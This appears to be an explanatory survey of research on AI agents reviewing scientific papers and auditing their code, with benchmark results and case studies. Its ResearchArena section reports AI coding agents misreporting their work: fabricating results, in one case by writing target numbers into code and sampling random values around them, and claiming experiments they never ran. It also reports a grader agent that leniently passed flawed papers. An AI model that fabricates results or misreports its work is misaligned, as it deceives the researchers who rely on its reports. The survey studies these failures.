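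Human reviewers rarely repeated each other. After a correction for GPT-5.4's errors, 3.4% of the pairs of criticisms from two different humans were similar, compared with 20.9% of the pairs from two different agents. The human figure is imprecise, since it was 6.0% before the correction and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 7.7%, but even the top of that interval is far below the agents' figure. In one example, all three agents reviewing a paper on predicting the forces between atoms objected to the same comparison, between a model trained on 133 structures and an older one trained on 133,500.

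A single agent covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's items, about the same as another human did (25.8%). Adding agents helped less than adding people might, because the agents repeated each other. Together, the three agents criticised 83.0% of the parts of the papers that a human reviewer criticised, but made only 46.3% of the reviewer's criticisms.

Of the agents' items, 26.0% had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists accepted 81.8% of these unmatched items as correct, compared with 84.4% of the matched ones, but less often considered them highly significant. Of the unmatched items, 48.1% were fully positive. AI reviews averaged 4.2 items each, so there was about one new and fully positive criticism for every two reviews ($4.2 \times 0.26 \times 0.481 \approx 0.53$).

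### What the agents found in the code

The scientists could also write comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 132 comments about strengths of the agents and 260 about weaknesses. In 28 comments, scientists praised the agents for inspecting the code. Only statistical rigour was praised more often, in 45 comments. The 28 comments concern 15 papers, and some repeat each other. For one paper, a scientist entered the same sentence for all three agents, saying that they exceeded the human reviewers only in checking the code.

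In a paper on brain disorders, for example, the authors reported a form of cross-validation with 1,000 random repetitions, but GPT-5.2 found that the code made 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. The authors also described nine predictors based on brain connections, but the code contained seven.

The case with the most serious implications concerned a wireless patch for monitoring health. The authors wrote that its motion sensor sampled at up to 800 Hz and captured frequencies from 0 to 400 Hz. These two numbers fit together, because a signal sampled $f_s$ times a second can represent frequencies only up to $f_s/2$. But Gemini 3.0 Pro opened the program for the patch's microcontroller and found a pause of 500 milliseconds in its main loop. If each pass through the loop takes one reading, then

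$$f_s \le \frac{1}{0.5\ \text{s}} = 2\ \text{Hz}, \qquad \frac{f_s}{2} \le 1\ \text{Hz}.$$

The program would be at least 400 times too slow for the published frequency plots. The grader also noticed that the serial connection ran at 9,600 baud. With the usual ten bits per byte, that is 960 bytes a second, or 1.2 bytes per reading at 800 Hz, too few for a sensor that measures three directions.

The scientist who rated this item also looked at the code and found a remark by the authors that the delay seemed necessary "in order not to clog the port". The scientist reasoned that if the experiments used that program, the authors must have recorded their data over a wire, and the claim of a working wireless system would be false.

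That condition matters because submitted code is not always the code that produced the data. The file was called sketch_may06a.ino, the kind of name the Arduino editor gives new programs by default, and the authors may have used a different version for the fast recordings. When the researchers later had GPT-5.4 rate the same item, it rejected the criticism for roughly this reason, while both scientists had accepted it. The disagreement depends on what the criticism is taken to claim. The submitted program can't reproduce the results, which is a legitimate objection for a reviewer to raise. Whether the published data are wrong is a separate question, and only the authors' records could answer it.

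The other case involves a leak between training and testing. The paper presented MUSE, a system that predicts interactions between proteins. It represents proteins as points in a network and known interactions as edges between them. To test such a system, researchers hide some of the edges and measure how well the model recovers them. One of MUSE's two models predicts extra edges from the proteins' structures, and the other learns from the network with those edges added. The paper described this as a way to fill gaps in the network.

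Gemini 3.0 Pro traced where the extra edges came from:

1. The structure model takes the protein pairs in the test set and makes predictions for them.
2. The training routine adds the resulting edges to the network.
3. The network model trains on this enlarged network.
4. The program measures its accuracy on the same test pairs.

The network model therefore has information about the test edges before it predicts them. A reader could learn from the manuscript that the authors added predicted edges, but not that these came from the test set. A scientist checked the code and confirmed the leak. GPT-5.2 also found that the same program used test results to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. The variable holding the best score had "valid" in its name, but there was no separate validation set.

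The paper reported improvements of 7.69% to 13.04% over the strongest earlier system. Both faults could inflate those numbers, but the criticisms don't show by how much. Measuring that would require a new training run with the faults corrected.

The scientists did not check all of the praised findings this carefully. Four of the 28 comments come from a scientist who had an AI confirm the criticism instead of checking it themselves. Another scientist wrote that they had not examined the code, and a third that they had not gone through all of it. One scientist said they do not regularly read code because of the time it takes. So some of the ratings for these items show only that the criticism looked plausible.

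Agents also exaggerated small inconsistencies in some of their code criticisms, according to nine comments. One of these inconsistencies may have been a simple mistake in units. An ecologist pointed out that code and text often come to differ slightly over the life of a paper.

Even the well-confirmed cases don't show how much the tools improved the reviews overall. All three agents had the same tools, and Kim and colleagues report no comparison with the same models without them. Finding the leak in MUSE required access to the code, but GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human might come from the tools, the model, the prompt or the limit of five items.

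### Criticisms of things that were not missing

The two most common complaints were about judgment. In 54 comments, scientists said that an agent didn't know what was normal in their field, and in 46 they said that it was too harsh or asked for something unrealistic. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 called a set of ecological models weak because their main variables explained 5% to 36% of the variation, but the ecologist rating this criticism considered 36% impressive. GPT-5.2 asked particle physicists to release calibration details that CERN normally keeps internal. Opening more of the paper's files would not have helped in either case.

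The most common reading failure, found in 37 comments, was claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Reviewing a study of future air pollution in China, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the authors had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes that correction in an equation and eight lines of text.

Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to context condensation but did not test that explanation. Rerunning the agents with condensation switched off would test it, as would checking the logs to see whether the overlooked passage was still in the record when the agent wrote its review.

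The published comments allow a rough check, because each is listed with the model it concerns. Gemini 3.0 Pro accounts for 15 of the 37, Claude Opus 4.5 for 13 and GPT-5.2 for 9. Claude Opus 4.5 had a context window about a fifth the size of the others, so it should stand out if a full window were the main cause, but it doesn't. This evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the comments were optional. Another form of the explanation also remains possible, because the harness condensed any agent's record after 200 events, however large its window.

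Several comments describe problems other than forgetting. Gemini 3.0 Pro said that a brain imaging paper lacked its imaging methods, which were there but had no heading of their own. It misinterpreted the term "zero-out" in a pollution study. In another paper it failed to find a methods section, and the scientist suspected that the model had not received the text properly.

In one case, GPT-5.2 correctly reported that some data files in its copy were empty. One scientist, who had downloaded the complete files, disagreed. A second scientist opened the copy prepared for the study, found the same files empty, and then located the full versions on GitHub. Condensation may explain some of the 37 comments, but not all.

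Figures drew fewer comments. Six comments describe a misread figure or caption. Claude Opus 4.5 read the best threshold in one plot as 0.4 when the curve peaked at 0.3, and missed small grey error bars in another. Some of the criticisms also relied on literature that appeared after the manuscript.

### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues turned their data into an automatic test of 78 papers called PeerReview Bench. An AI meta-reviewer, an agent with access to the paper's files, replaces the scientists and rates each of a grader's items by the same three questions. Precision is the share of the grader's items that the meta-reviewer rates fully positive, and recall is the share of the humans' fully positive items that the grader also raised.

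With a limit of five items per paper, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.81% and a recall of 26.55%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 93.81 \times 26.55}{93.81 + 26.55} \approx 41.4.$$

Nearly everything it wrote met the standard, but it missed almost three quarters of what the humans had found, partly because of the limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, recall rose to 42.32% and precision did not fall. The table compares these settings of their public service, CMU Paper Reviewer, with two other services. OpenAIReview is another public tool for reviewing papers.

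| Service and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Items per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU, GPT-5.4, up to 5 items | 93.81 | 26.55 | 41.38 | 3.60 |
| CMU, GPT-5.4, up to 15 items | 95.46 | 42.32 | 58.64 | 7.35 |
| CMU, Claude Opus 4.7, up to 5 items | 71.47 | 39.00 | 50.46 | 4.73 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 59.84 | 45.43 | 51.65 | 11.08 |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.57 | 40.98 | 47.88 | 18.64 |

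The Stanford Agentic Reviewer had the highest recall even though it does not read the code. The CMU Paper Reviewer website lists the 95.5% precision alongside an average of 4.7 items, but in the paper that precision is for the setting with 7.35 items.

The precision figures need more caution than the recall figures because they depend on the AI meta-reviewer's judgment of quality. In the original study, scientists considered 60.0% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, but on PeerReview Bench the same model has a precision of 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the number rises from 53.1% to 75.5%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro only from 50.2% to 53.4%. Some difference is expected because the researchers generated new reviews for the benchmark, but such large and uneven gains suggest that the meta-reviewer is more lenient than the scientists, and more lenient towards some models than others.

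The researchers tested three models as meta-reviewers on the 908 items that two scientists had rated. On correctness, the models agreed with the first scientist 81.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the second scientist agreed with the first 85.8% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach here because most of the items were correct.

In this role, GPT-5.4 made 54 errors on the 779 items where both scientists agreed about correctness. A program that called every item correct would have made 36, one for each item that both scientists rejected. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of those 36, and ten of the 13 came from AI graders. One was the mistaken claim about the uncorrected bias in the air pollution study, which it accepted for reasons unrelated to that bias. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 too readily accepts claims written in precise technical language. A grader could therefore improve its precision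 on the benchmark by using more technical language, without being right more often.

### A more favourable result for AI reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reports a more one-sided result. It uses papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to review drafts before journal submission. The service asks for comprehensive, constructive reviews of at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. The comparison covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026.

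Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews. GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better without being told who wrote them, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

This last finding conflicts with the Nature-family study, in which the best human reviewers were correct more often than any agent. The newer model may partly explain the difference. The two studies also defined errors differently. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, which can reveal misreadings but not demands that a specialist would consider unreasonable.

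King and Worthington used a judge from another company so that it would not rate reviews from its own model family, and they rewrote human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style alone affected the result. But models from different companies can still share a standard. When Kim and colleagues had models from three companies rate the significance of the same items, the models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with the scientists' ratings (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88, against 0.43 to 0.55). The former editors' judgments are therefore the stronger evidence that people also prefer the AI reviews.

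King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who wrote each review. The editors preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns the range of points and the other overall review quality. In the Nature-family study, too, people made a greater number of useful points, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's points were useful.

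King and Worthington tested their AI reviewer under two conditions. In the first, it had no tools and worked from the manuscript, including its figures and tables, with the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In the second, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. It had no access to code or data in either condition. Because both the prompt and the web access changed, a difference between the conditions could not be attributed to searching alone.

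## The same papers graded with and without their code and logs

Measuring what access to a paper's files adds requires grading the same papers with and without the files. Kim and colleagues gave all their agents the same tools, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of file access. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this comparison in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, using ResearchArena, a collection of 117 computer-science papers that AI agents wrote on their own.

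### The scores in ResearchArena

Three general-purpose coding agents wrote the papers: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, such as compiler optimization, computer vision and privacy. For every paper, the agent proposed an idea, planned and ran experiments, and wrote up the results. The plan, code, logs and results stayed in its workspace.

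Zhang and colleagues then judged each paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the manuscript-only grader, received just the PDF. The artifact-aware grade is the average of scores from the three agents that had written the papers. Each agent reviewed all 117 papers, including its own, with read-only access to the workspaces. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper, along with its files and AI reviews, for integrity problems. They gave no scores but concluded that none of the papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

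The table shows the average scores out of 10. The first row is the manuscript-only grader, and the others had the workspace.

| Grader | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Artifact-aware average | 4.59 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Codex as grader | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude Code as grader | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Kimi Code as grader | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

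The average artifact-aware grade was lower for all three writing agents, by 0.42 to 0.86 points. The difference varied much more across individual papers, and for about one in five the artifact-aware grade was higher. The Stanford grader gave 12 papers a score of 6 or more. Only one paper's artifact-aware grade reached 6, and that paper wasn't among the 12. The largest drop was from 5.3 to 0, for a Kimi Code paper on differential privacy.

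### What the workspaces revealed

Human inspectors sorted the problems into three types. The first, which Zhang and colleagues call "fabricated results", covers numbers in the paper that don't match the experiment's outputs, descriptions of the setup that don't match the code, and faulty references. The second is an "underpowered" experiment, which is too small for its claim, for instance because it uses one small dataset or one random seed. The third is a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a planned comparison that the agent never ran.

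| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers and setup mismatched | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Either numbers or setup mismatched | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution mismatched | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The paper gives the rate of mismatch between paper and artifacts as 5% for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code, a fifteenfold spread. But a breakdown on Zhang and colleagues' project page shows that these figures count only papers with both kinds of mismatch. Including papers with just one kind raises the rates to 13% and 100%, about an eightfold spread, and puts Claude Code much closer to Kimi Code than to Codex.

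"Fabricated" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A setting in the text that differs from the configuration file counts as a mismatch, but it can be an honest mistake. According to the project page, most of the faulty references are to real papers but give the wrong authors or venue.

In other cases, the results were clearly invented. For one paper on adapting vision models, Kimi Code wrote target results into the program and generated the "measurements" by sampling random numbers around them. The published results were almost identical to those targets. The paper's artifact-aware grade was 2.67, compared with 4.4 from the Stanford grader.

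Comparing a paper with its results file may not expose this kind of invention, because the two can agree. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on reports about short scientific programs. A conventional program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. An AI auditor that could also read the code flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer itself, which would be much harder with the code for a large experiment.

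Even when a grader finds a fault, the grade may not reflect it. A paper on compilers by Claude Code claimed tests on 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. The Stanford grader gave the paper 5.6, and the artifact-aware grade was 5.33.

A careful reader, however, can often spot underpowered experiments without the workspace. Codex described many of its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. One of them tested a single model on one set of small images, and both facts were in the paper. But checking an experiment against its plan requires the plan, which human authors rarely submit. Kimi Code planned the most experiments per paper (13.2, compared with 5.7 for Codex) and departed from its plans most often.

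### How much of the drop comes from access

The two grades differ in much more than access, including which models produced them. If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware grader, every average would have gone up by about three quarters of a point. With Codex alone, the averages would have fallen by 1.0 to 2.6 points. The three artifact-aware graders had the same access and instructions, but their averages across all 117 papers were 2.89, 3.95 and 5.69. The gap between the highest and lowest is about four times the overall drop from the manuscript-only grade.

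Codex's papers lost only half as much as the others. This seems to fit their lower rate of mismatches, but the result comes from one grader. When Claude Code and Kimi Code graded, both preferred Claude Code's papers to Codex's by about half a point, as the Stanford grader did. Only Codex preferred its own papers to Claude Code's, by a full point. It may have been the best at finding mismatches, since it flagged the most fabricated results and the researchers confirmed that most of its reports were valid. But it may also have favoured its own style of work.

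The graders' instructions also affect the comparison. The artifact-aware graders could give only even scores, so a paper that deserved a 5 had to get a 4 or a 6. Their threshold for acceptance was 8, while Zhang and colleagues treat 6 as the threshold for the Stanford grader. They were also told to reject a paper automatically, with a score of 4 or lower, if a reference didn't exist or a reported number didn't match the results file, so part of the drop comes from how they were told to penalize faults. They also had to make at least five online searches to assess novelty and look up the references, and a grader could do both without the workspace.

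Kimi Code often failed to apply the rejection rule. The human inspection found that 34 of its own 39 papers had numbers that didn't match their outputs, yet as a grader it gave all 39 an average of 5.0. According to the project page, its integrity checks were the most superficial of the three and sometimes produced false alarms.

Wording alone can have a large effect on an AI judge. Dong showed an auditor the same programs with two descriptions of the task. One opened with the whole scientific problem, and the other named the single step the program was supposed to perform. Switching from the first to the second cut the share of correct programs that the auditor flagged in at least one of eight readings from 68.7% to 36.0%. The share of defective programs it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

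The best sign that access matters is that the score gap differed between topics. Codex's papers scored 0.66 points lower with the artifact-aware graders on the eight topics that needed a graphics processor, but only 0.02 points lower on the other five. If those graders were simply harsher, both groups would have dropped by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers in fields such as computer vision look more polished but their experiments fail more often. But the reviewing instructions also varied by field, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access either.

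To know how much of the 0.42 to 0.86 points is due to access, the same three agents would have to grade only the manuscripts, with the same scale and as many of the same instructions as possible. That test has not been done. The evidence that access exposes particular faults is much stronger, because people checked those faults against the files.

The artifact-aware grades also lack a human baseline, so it isn't known whether human-written papers would lose as many points once a grader opened their code. The Stanford grader scored 200 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, but no artifact-aware grader reviewed them. The Stanford grader gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. Human reviewers gave them averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a wider gap partly because conferences use reviewers' scores to decide what to accept.

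### One model, with and without the files

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash performed with the paper alone and with the paper plus the code and logs of the whole research process. Only the material differed, and the detection rules stayed the same. The papers came from two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

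The model answered a yes-or-no question about one of four flaws. For each flaw there were 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A false alarm means the model reported the flaw in a project that didn't have it.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
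| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it found 78.3% of the flaws, up from 47.0%, and raised fewer false alarms. The files therefore made it better at distinguishing sound projects from flawed ones, rather than just more likely to flag any project.

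Some of this gain comes from how the test was made. Data leakage was rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues created it by editing the code and logs of existing projects. A leak added after the paper is finished may leave no trace in the text. They also planted some cases of metric misuse, but detection of the other two flaws improved as well. Because they added logs and code together, the overall result doesn't show which helped more.

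An editor would also meet flawed papers less often than the model did. Suppose that one project in ten had a given flaw. At the overall rates in the study, the share of the model's warnings that were right would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.783}{0.1 \times 0.783 + 0.9 \times 0.300} \approx 22\%.$$

With the paper alone, about 11% of warnings would be correct. Access to the code and logs would double that share, but most warnings would still be wrong.

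Both studies used AI-written papers, which are an unusually favourable case for a grader that reads code and logs. The agents saved complete records in a standard layout, and at least in ResearchArena they made many mistakes for a grader to find. Human authors often submit partial code, and few keep a log of every failed run. Many of the repositories that the PaperDoctor system tried to run lacked the information it needed.

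For human-written papers, the evidence that access to code and logs helps comes mostly from individual cases. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues wrote that Gemini 3.0 Pro had found a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes comparing manuscript-only and code-based review on accepted papers with public artifacts. Experts would first map each claim to its evidence, and some versions of the papers would contain planted defects. The proposal doesn't include results.

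### Judges that can inspect an environment

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI judges, tests the same idea on simpler material. It contains 516 attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks that involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. The judge decides whether each attempt succeeded or, for searches, whether each item in the answer is right.

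A judge without tools reads only the record of the attempt. For the file, database and office tasks, a judge with tools can also inspect the result, because the researchers replay the agent's actions to recreate the state it left the computer in. For search tasks, the judge can visit web pages.

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain depended heavily on the task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint files but less than 2 on databases. A better model could also make up for a lack of tools, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any.

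Tools sometimes made the judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. When Shi and colleagues moved GPT-5-mini to a harness that made it write out its reasoning before every action, it scored 51.1 on broad web searches, compared with 60.8 without tools. On searches that required several steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised many more correct answers with tools, but it also accepted 36% of wrong answers, up from 21%. A paper grader with the same problem would approve more false claims.

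One of the failures that Shi and colleagues describe could easily happen to a paper grader. An agent had to find a certain mathematics paper and rename it `answer.html`, but it read 51 files and renamed none of them. The judge looked for `answer.html` and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the benchmark recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier statement as the verdict. They classify this as a failure to call tools, although the judge had made the right check. The final score alone doesn't reveal an error like this, so it is worth comparing a sample of scores with the reasoning behind them.

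In the other case, an agent had to repair a program for recognising objects in 3D scans. One layer of the network took 256 input values when it should have taken 512. The agent did not change that layer and instead added an unrelated line that stored some index numbers. The judge read the whole file but spent most of its effort following those index numbers through the program, and it never checked the size of the faulty layer. The edit drew the judge's attention away from the fault, and an author's account of a method could similarly lead a grader to check only the parts the author discusses.

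These cases fit the wider pattern of errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge, failed to use a tool in about 4% of its errors on the multi-step searches and used the wrong tool in about 2%. In the rest, it misread what the tool returned or reasoned badly from correct evidence.

### Removing one tool at a time

Even the best-controlled of these comparisons changes several kinds of access at once. An ablation can separate their effects by removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. *FactReview* (2026) reports an ablation of a grader that checks a paper's claims against the literature, the experimental design and the code. Removing the literature check reduced the share of known issues the grader found by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other single check. Removing code inspection changed the overall results less, partly because many of the papers had no code to inspect.

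The test of running code covered the 28 papers that had code. When the grader couldn't run the code, its coverage of the claims fell from 80.0% to 76.8%, and its rate of false support (marking an unsupported claim as supported) rose from 6.5% to 8.0%. Both changes are small and come from few papers. They may be small partly because many runs fail. Of 56 planned tasks, 24 were valid without repairs to the code, and 36 were valid after three rounds of repair.

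Running code can't replace reading it, as a case in *ScientistOne* (2026) shows. One paper in its audit described a method called STAR, which used a compact encoding to detect conflicts and a fast approximation of the cost. The submitted code contained neither and instead ran a full simulation at every step. A grader that only reran the code could at best have confirmed the paper's score, and would have missed that the code used a different method.

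No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a paper grader with only the figures removed. The nearest test is AJ-Bench, which gave judges of office tasks screenshots, a text listing of what was on the screen, or both. Screenshots alone worked best for Word documents, while the text listing alone did about as well as both together for PowerPoint. This result may not carry over to papers, because a plot saved as an image usually has no accompanying text listing.

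## Audits of the code behind published papers

Human authors usually share less of their code and records than the AI agents in ResearchArena did, and reviewers rarely have time to read what is shared. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system, AuditOwl, to check 100 randomly sampled empirical papers from the conference's main track against their code. AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of them. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and 388 were of high or medium severity. Because the sample is random, these results are better evidence of ordinary practice than striking single cases, such as the health patch whose code was too slow for its reported 800 Hz.

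AuditOwl first traces a paper's claims to the code that should support them. Where the two differ, it records the discrepancy and cites the relevant places in the paper and the code. If it can, it also writes a short program to test the discrepancy. It then tries to refute each finding in a separate pass before adding it to the report.

About half of the findings have an executable check. Suppose a paper gives a dropout rate of 0.1 (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). A check could build the model from the paper's code and print the rate it uses. This takes seconds, while retraining the model might take days, but it tests only the setting and not the reported accuracy.

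Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between a paper's description and its code. Others were technical bugs and serious methodological problems. For just 8% of the papers, AuditOwl found the code that produced each of the results it traced.

That 8% comes from a strict measure, since one missing script excludes a paper. If a paper had ten results and each had a 78% chance of having its code, all ten would have it about 8% of the time ($0.78^{10} \approx 0.08$). A result without code may still be correct, and AuditOwl may have missed some scripts in unfamiliar repositories.

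### What the human check measured

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 findings from 30 of the papers. They judged two findings (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial, for a combined 10.0%. The 1.7% figure is imprecise because it rests on so few errors. Even if the findings were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 6%. Still, graduate students rejected far more of PaperDoctor's findings, although a mismatch between a sentence and a line of code is easier to confirm than a complaint about an experiment's design.

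The check measures precision but not how many faults AuditOwl missed, because the researchers saw only the faults it reported. The adversarial pass may lower recall, because some of the doubtful findings it removes are probably true.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that models found, in papers that evaluate public policies. Recall was around 30% for the first reasoning models, and in July 2026 one model reached 99% on papers with a single error. But high recall can come with many false alarms. Dong cites a test on constructed statistical workflows in which language models caught nearly all the planted flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

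Iversen and colleagues describe AuditOwl's cost as reasonable, and the price of this kind of work is falling quickly. In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark, the lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission gave a "critical" rating to a configuration file that named the models gpt-5, o3 and o4-mini, because they supposedly did not exist as of January 2025. OpenAI released all three later that year, so this was a false alarm caused by the auditor's outdated information. A second pass needs to catch such errors, but the same model could easily repeat them unless it searched the web.

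### Searching in both directions

An auditor that starts from a paper's claims and compares each with the matching code can find conflicts, where the code does something else, and code omissions, where the code is missing. It will usually miss paper omissions, where the code does something important that the paper doesn't mention, because no sentence in the paper prompts it to look. The leak of test edges in MUSE was partly a paper omission, since the manuscript didn't say where the extra edges came from.

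In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches from paper to code and from code to paper. In the paper-to-code search, one agent extracts claims from the paper under six headings: algorithm, model, loss, evaluation, data and training. If a claim depends on another source, as when the paper reuses an earlier paper's data split, the agent looks up that source. A second agent searches the repository and marks each claim as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found.

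Papers are usually less precise than code, which causes false alarms. If a paper says only that the authors normalised their data, several implementations would fit, and an agent checking for one of them may report a conflict when it finds another. Dude therefore has two agents negotiate. The paper-side agent checks whether each objection is based on the paper's text and, if not, writes a more exact description from that text. The code-side agent then compares the code with the new description. Most claims are settled within two rounds.

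In the other direction, an agent goes through the repository for notable choices that the first search did not cover. It can report too much, because most code is routine and no author would describe it. One filter gives the agent guidance on what counts as notable in each category. Another depends on the paper's subject. Liu and colleagues give the example of code that stores a model's numbers in eight bits to save memory. A paper about compressing models has to mention this, while a paper about a new classification architecture may not need to.

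Dude was tested on SciCoQA, a collection of real discrepancies between papers and their code. The best single models had earlier found fewer than half of these discrepancies. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 71.5% | 0.71 |
| One agent, told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 0.75 |
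| Several agents searching both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 1.04 |
| Several agents debating | 59.8% | 93.2% | 72.9% | 1.28 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 86.6% | 0.76 |

The percentages are consistent with Dude finding 74 of 92 known discrepancies and the single agent finding 54, with about five false alarms each. Searching both ways without the negotiation and filters found 69 but raised about 24 false alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed only the filters from Dude, it found one more real discrepancy but raised about 21 more false alarms. Recall improved most for paper omissions, by an average of 28.5 points across four models.

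The precision figures exclude valid discrepancies that a method reported but SciCoQA did not list. Recall covers only the listed discrepancies. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided which reports matched them.

On 20 recent conference papers with public code, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, compared with 29 and 3 for the single agent. That is just over two valid discrepancies per paper. AuditOwl's figure is seven, but the two aren't comparable because Liu and colleagues selected their papers and filtered out minor points, while many of AuditOwl's findings concern incomplete code.

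### Code that runs, reproduces and is right

AuditOwl and Dude compare a description with a program. An editor may also want to know whether the program runs, whether it gives the reported number, and whether it carries out the right analysis. A program that passes one of these checks may still fail the next.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, give a small invented example. A paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The authors' script runs without trouble but prints 0.64 and 0.36. The explanation is in the numbers, since

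$$\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80, \qquad \sqrt{0.36} = 0.60.$$

The script computes the mean squared error but doesn't take the square root. So the code runs but doesn't reproduce the table, which may well be correct. Rerunning the script can't show whether squared error is a sensible way to compare these models.

The opposite case, in which code reproduces a wrong result, is more worrying because nothing looks amiss. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from checks done by people. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), teams organised by the Institute for Replication re-examined 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. The articles appeared in 2022 and 2023 in 12 journals that required authors to share data and code. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each reproduction and its robustness checks.

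About 85% of the results were computationally reproducible, meaning that the original data and code gave the published numbers. The teams repaired file paths and installed missing packages without counting these as failures. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank blog post by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), gives the count as 26 articles. Only about 17 articles failed to reproduce, so the faulty code in at least nine of the 26 must still have produced the published numbers.

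Some of the errors were large. One set of authors had duplicated a large number of observations, and others had mislabelled the main treatment variable or used a different model from the one in their article. Not every error changed a conclusion. The true number of errors is probably higher, because only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it, and mistakes in cleaning can't be seen from the cleaned file alone.

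Rewriting an analysis from scratch tests it better than rerunning it, because a rerun repeats the authors' mistakes. The teams recoded an analysis in different software in 23 cases. The results had major differences for 3 studies and minor differences for 10.

Even correct code reflects choices that another researcher might make differently, such as which control variables to include. When the teams tried reasonable alternatives on the same data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The share was only 45% when they changed the dependent variable. These tests show how much a conclusion depends on such choices, though they don't identify one right analysis. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the result of a check also depends on who carries it out.

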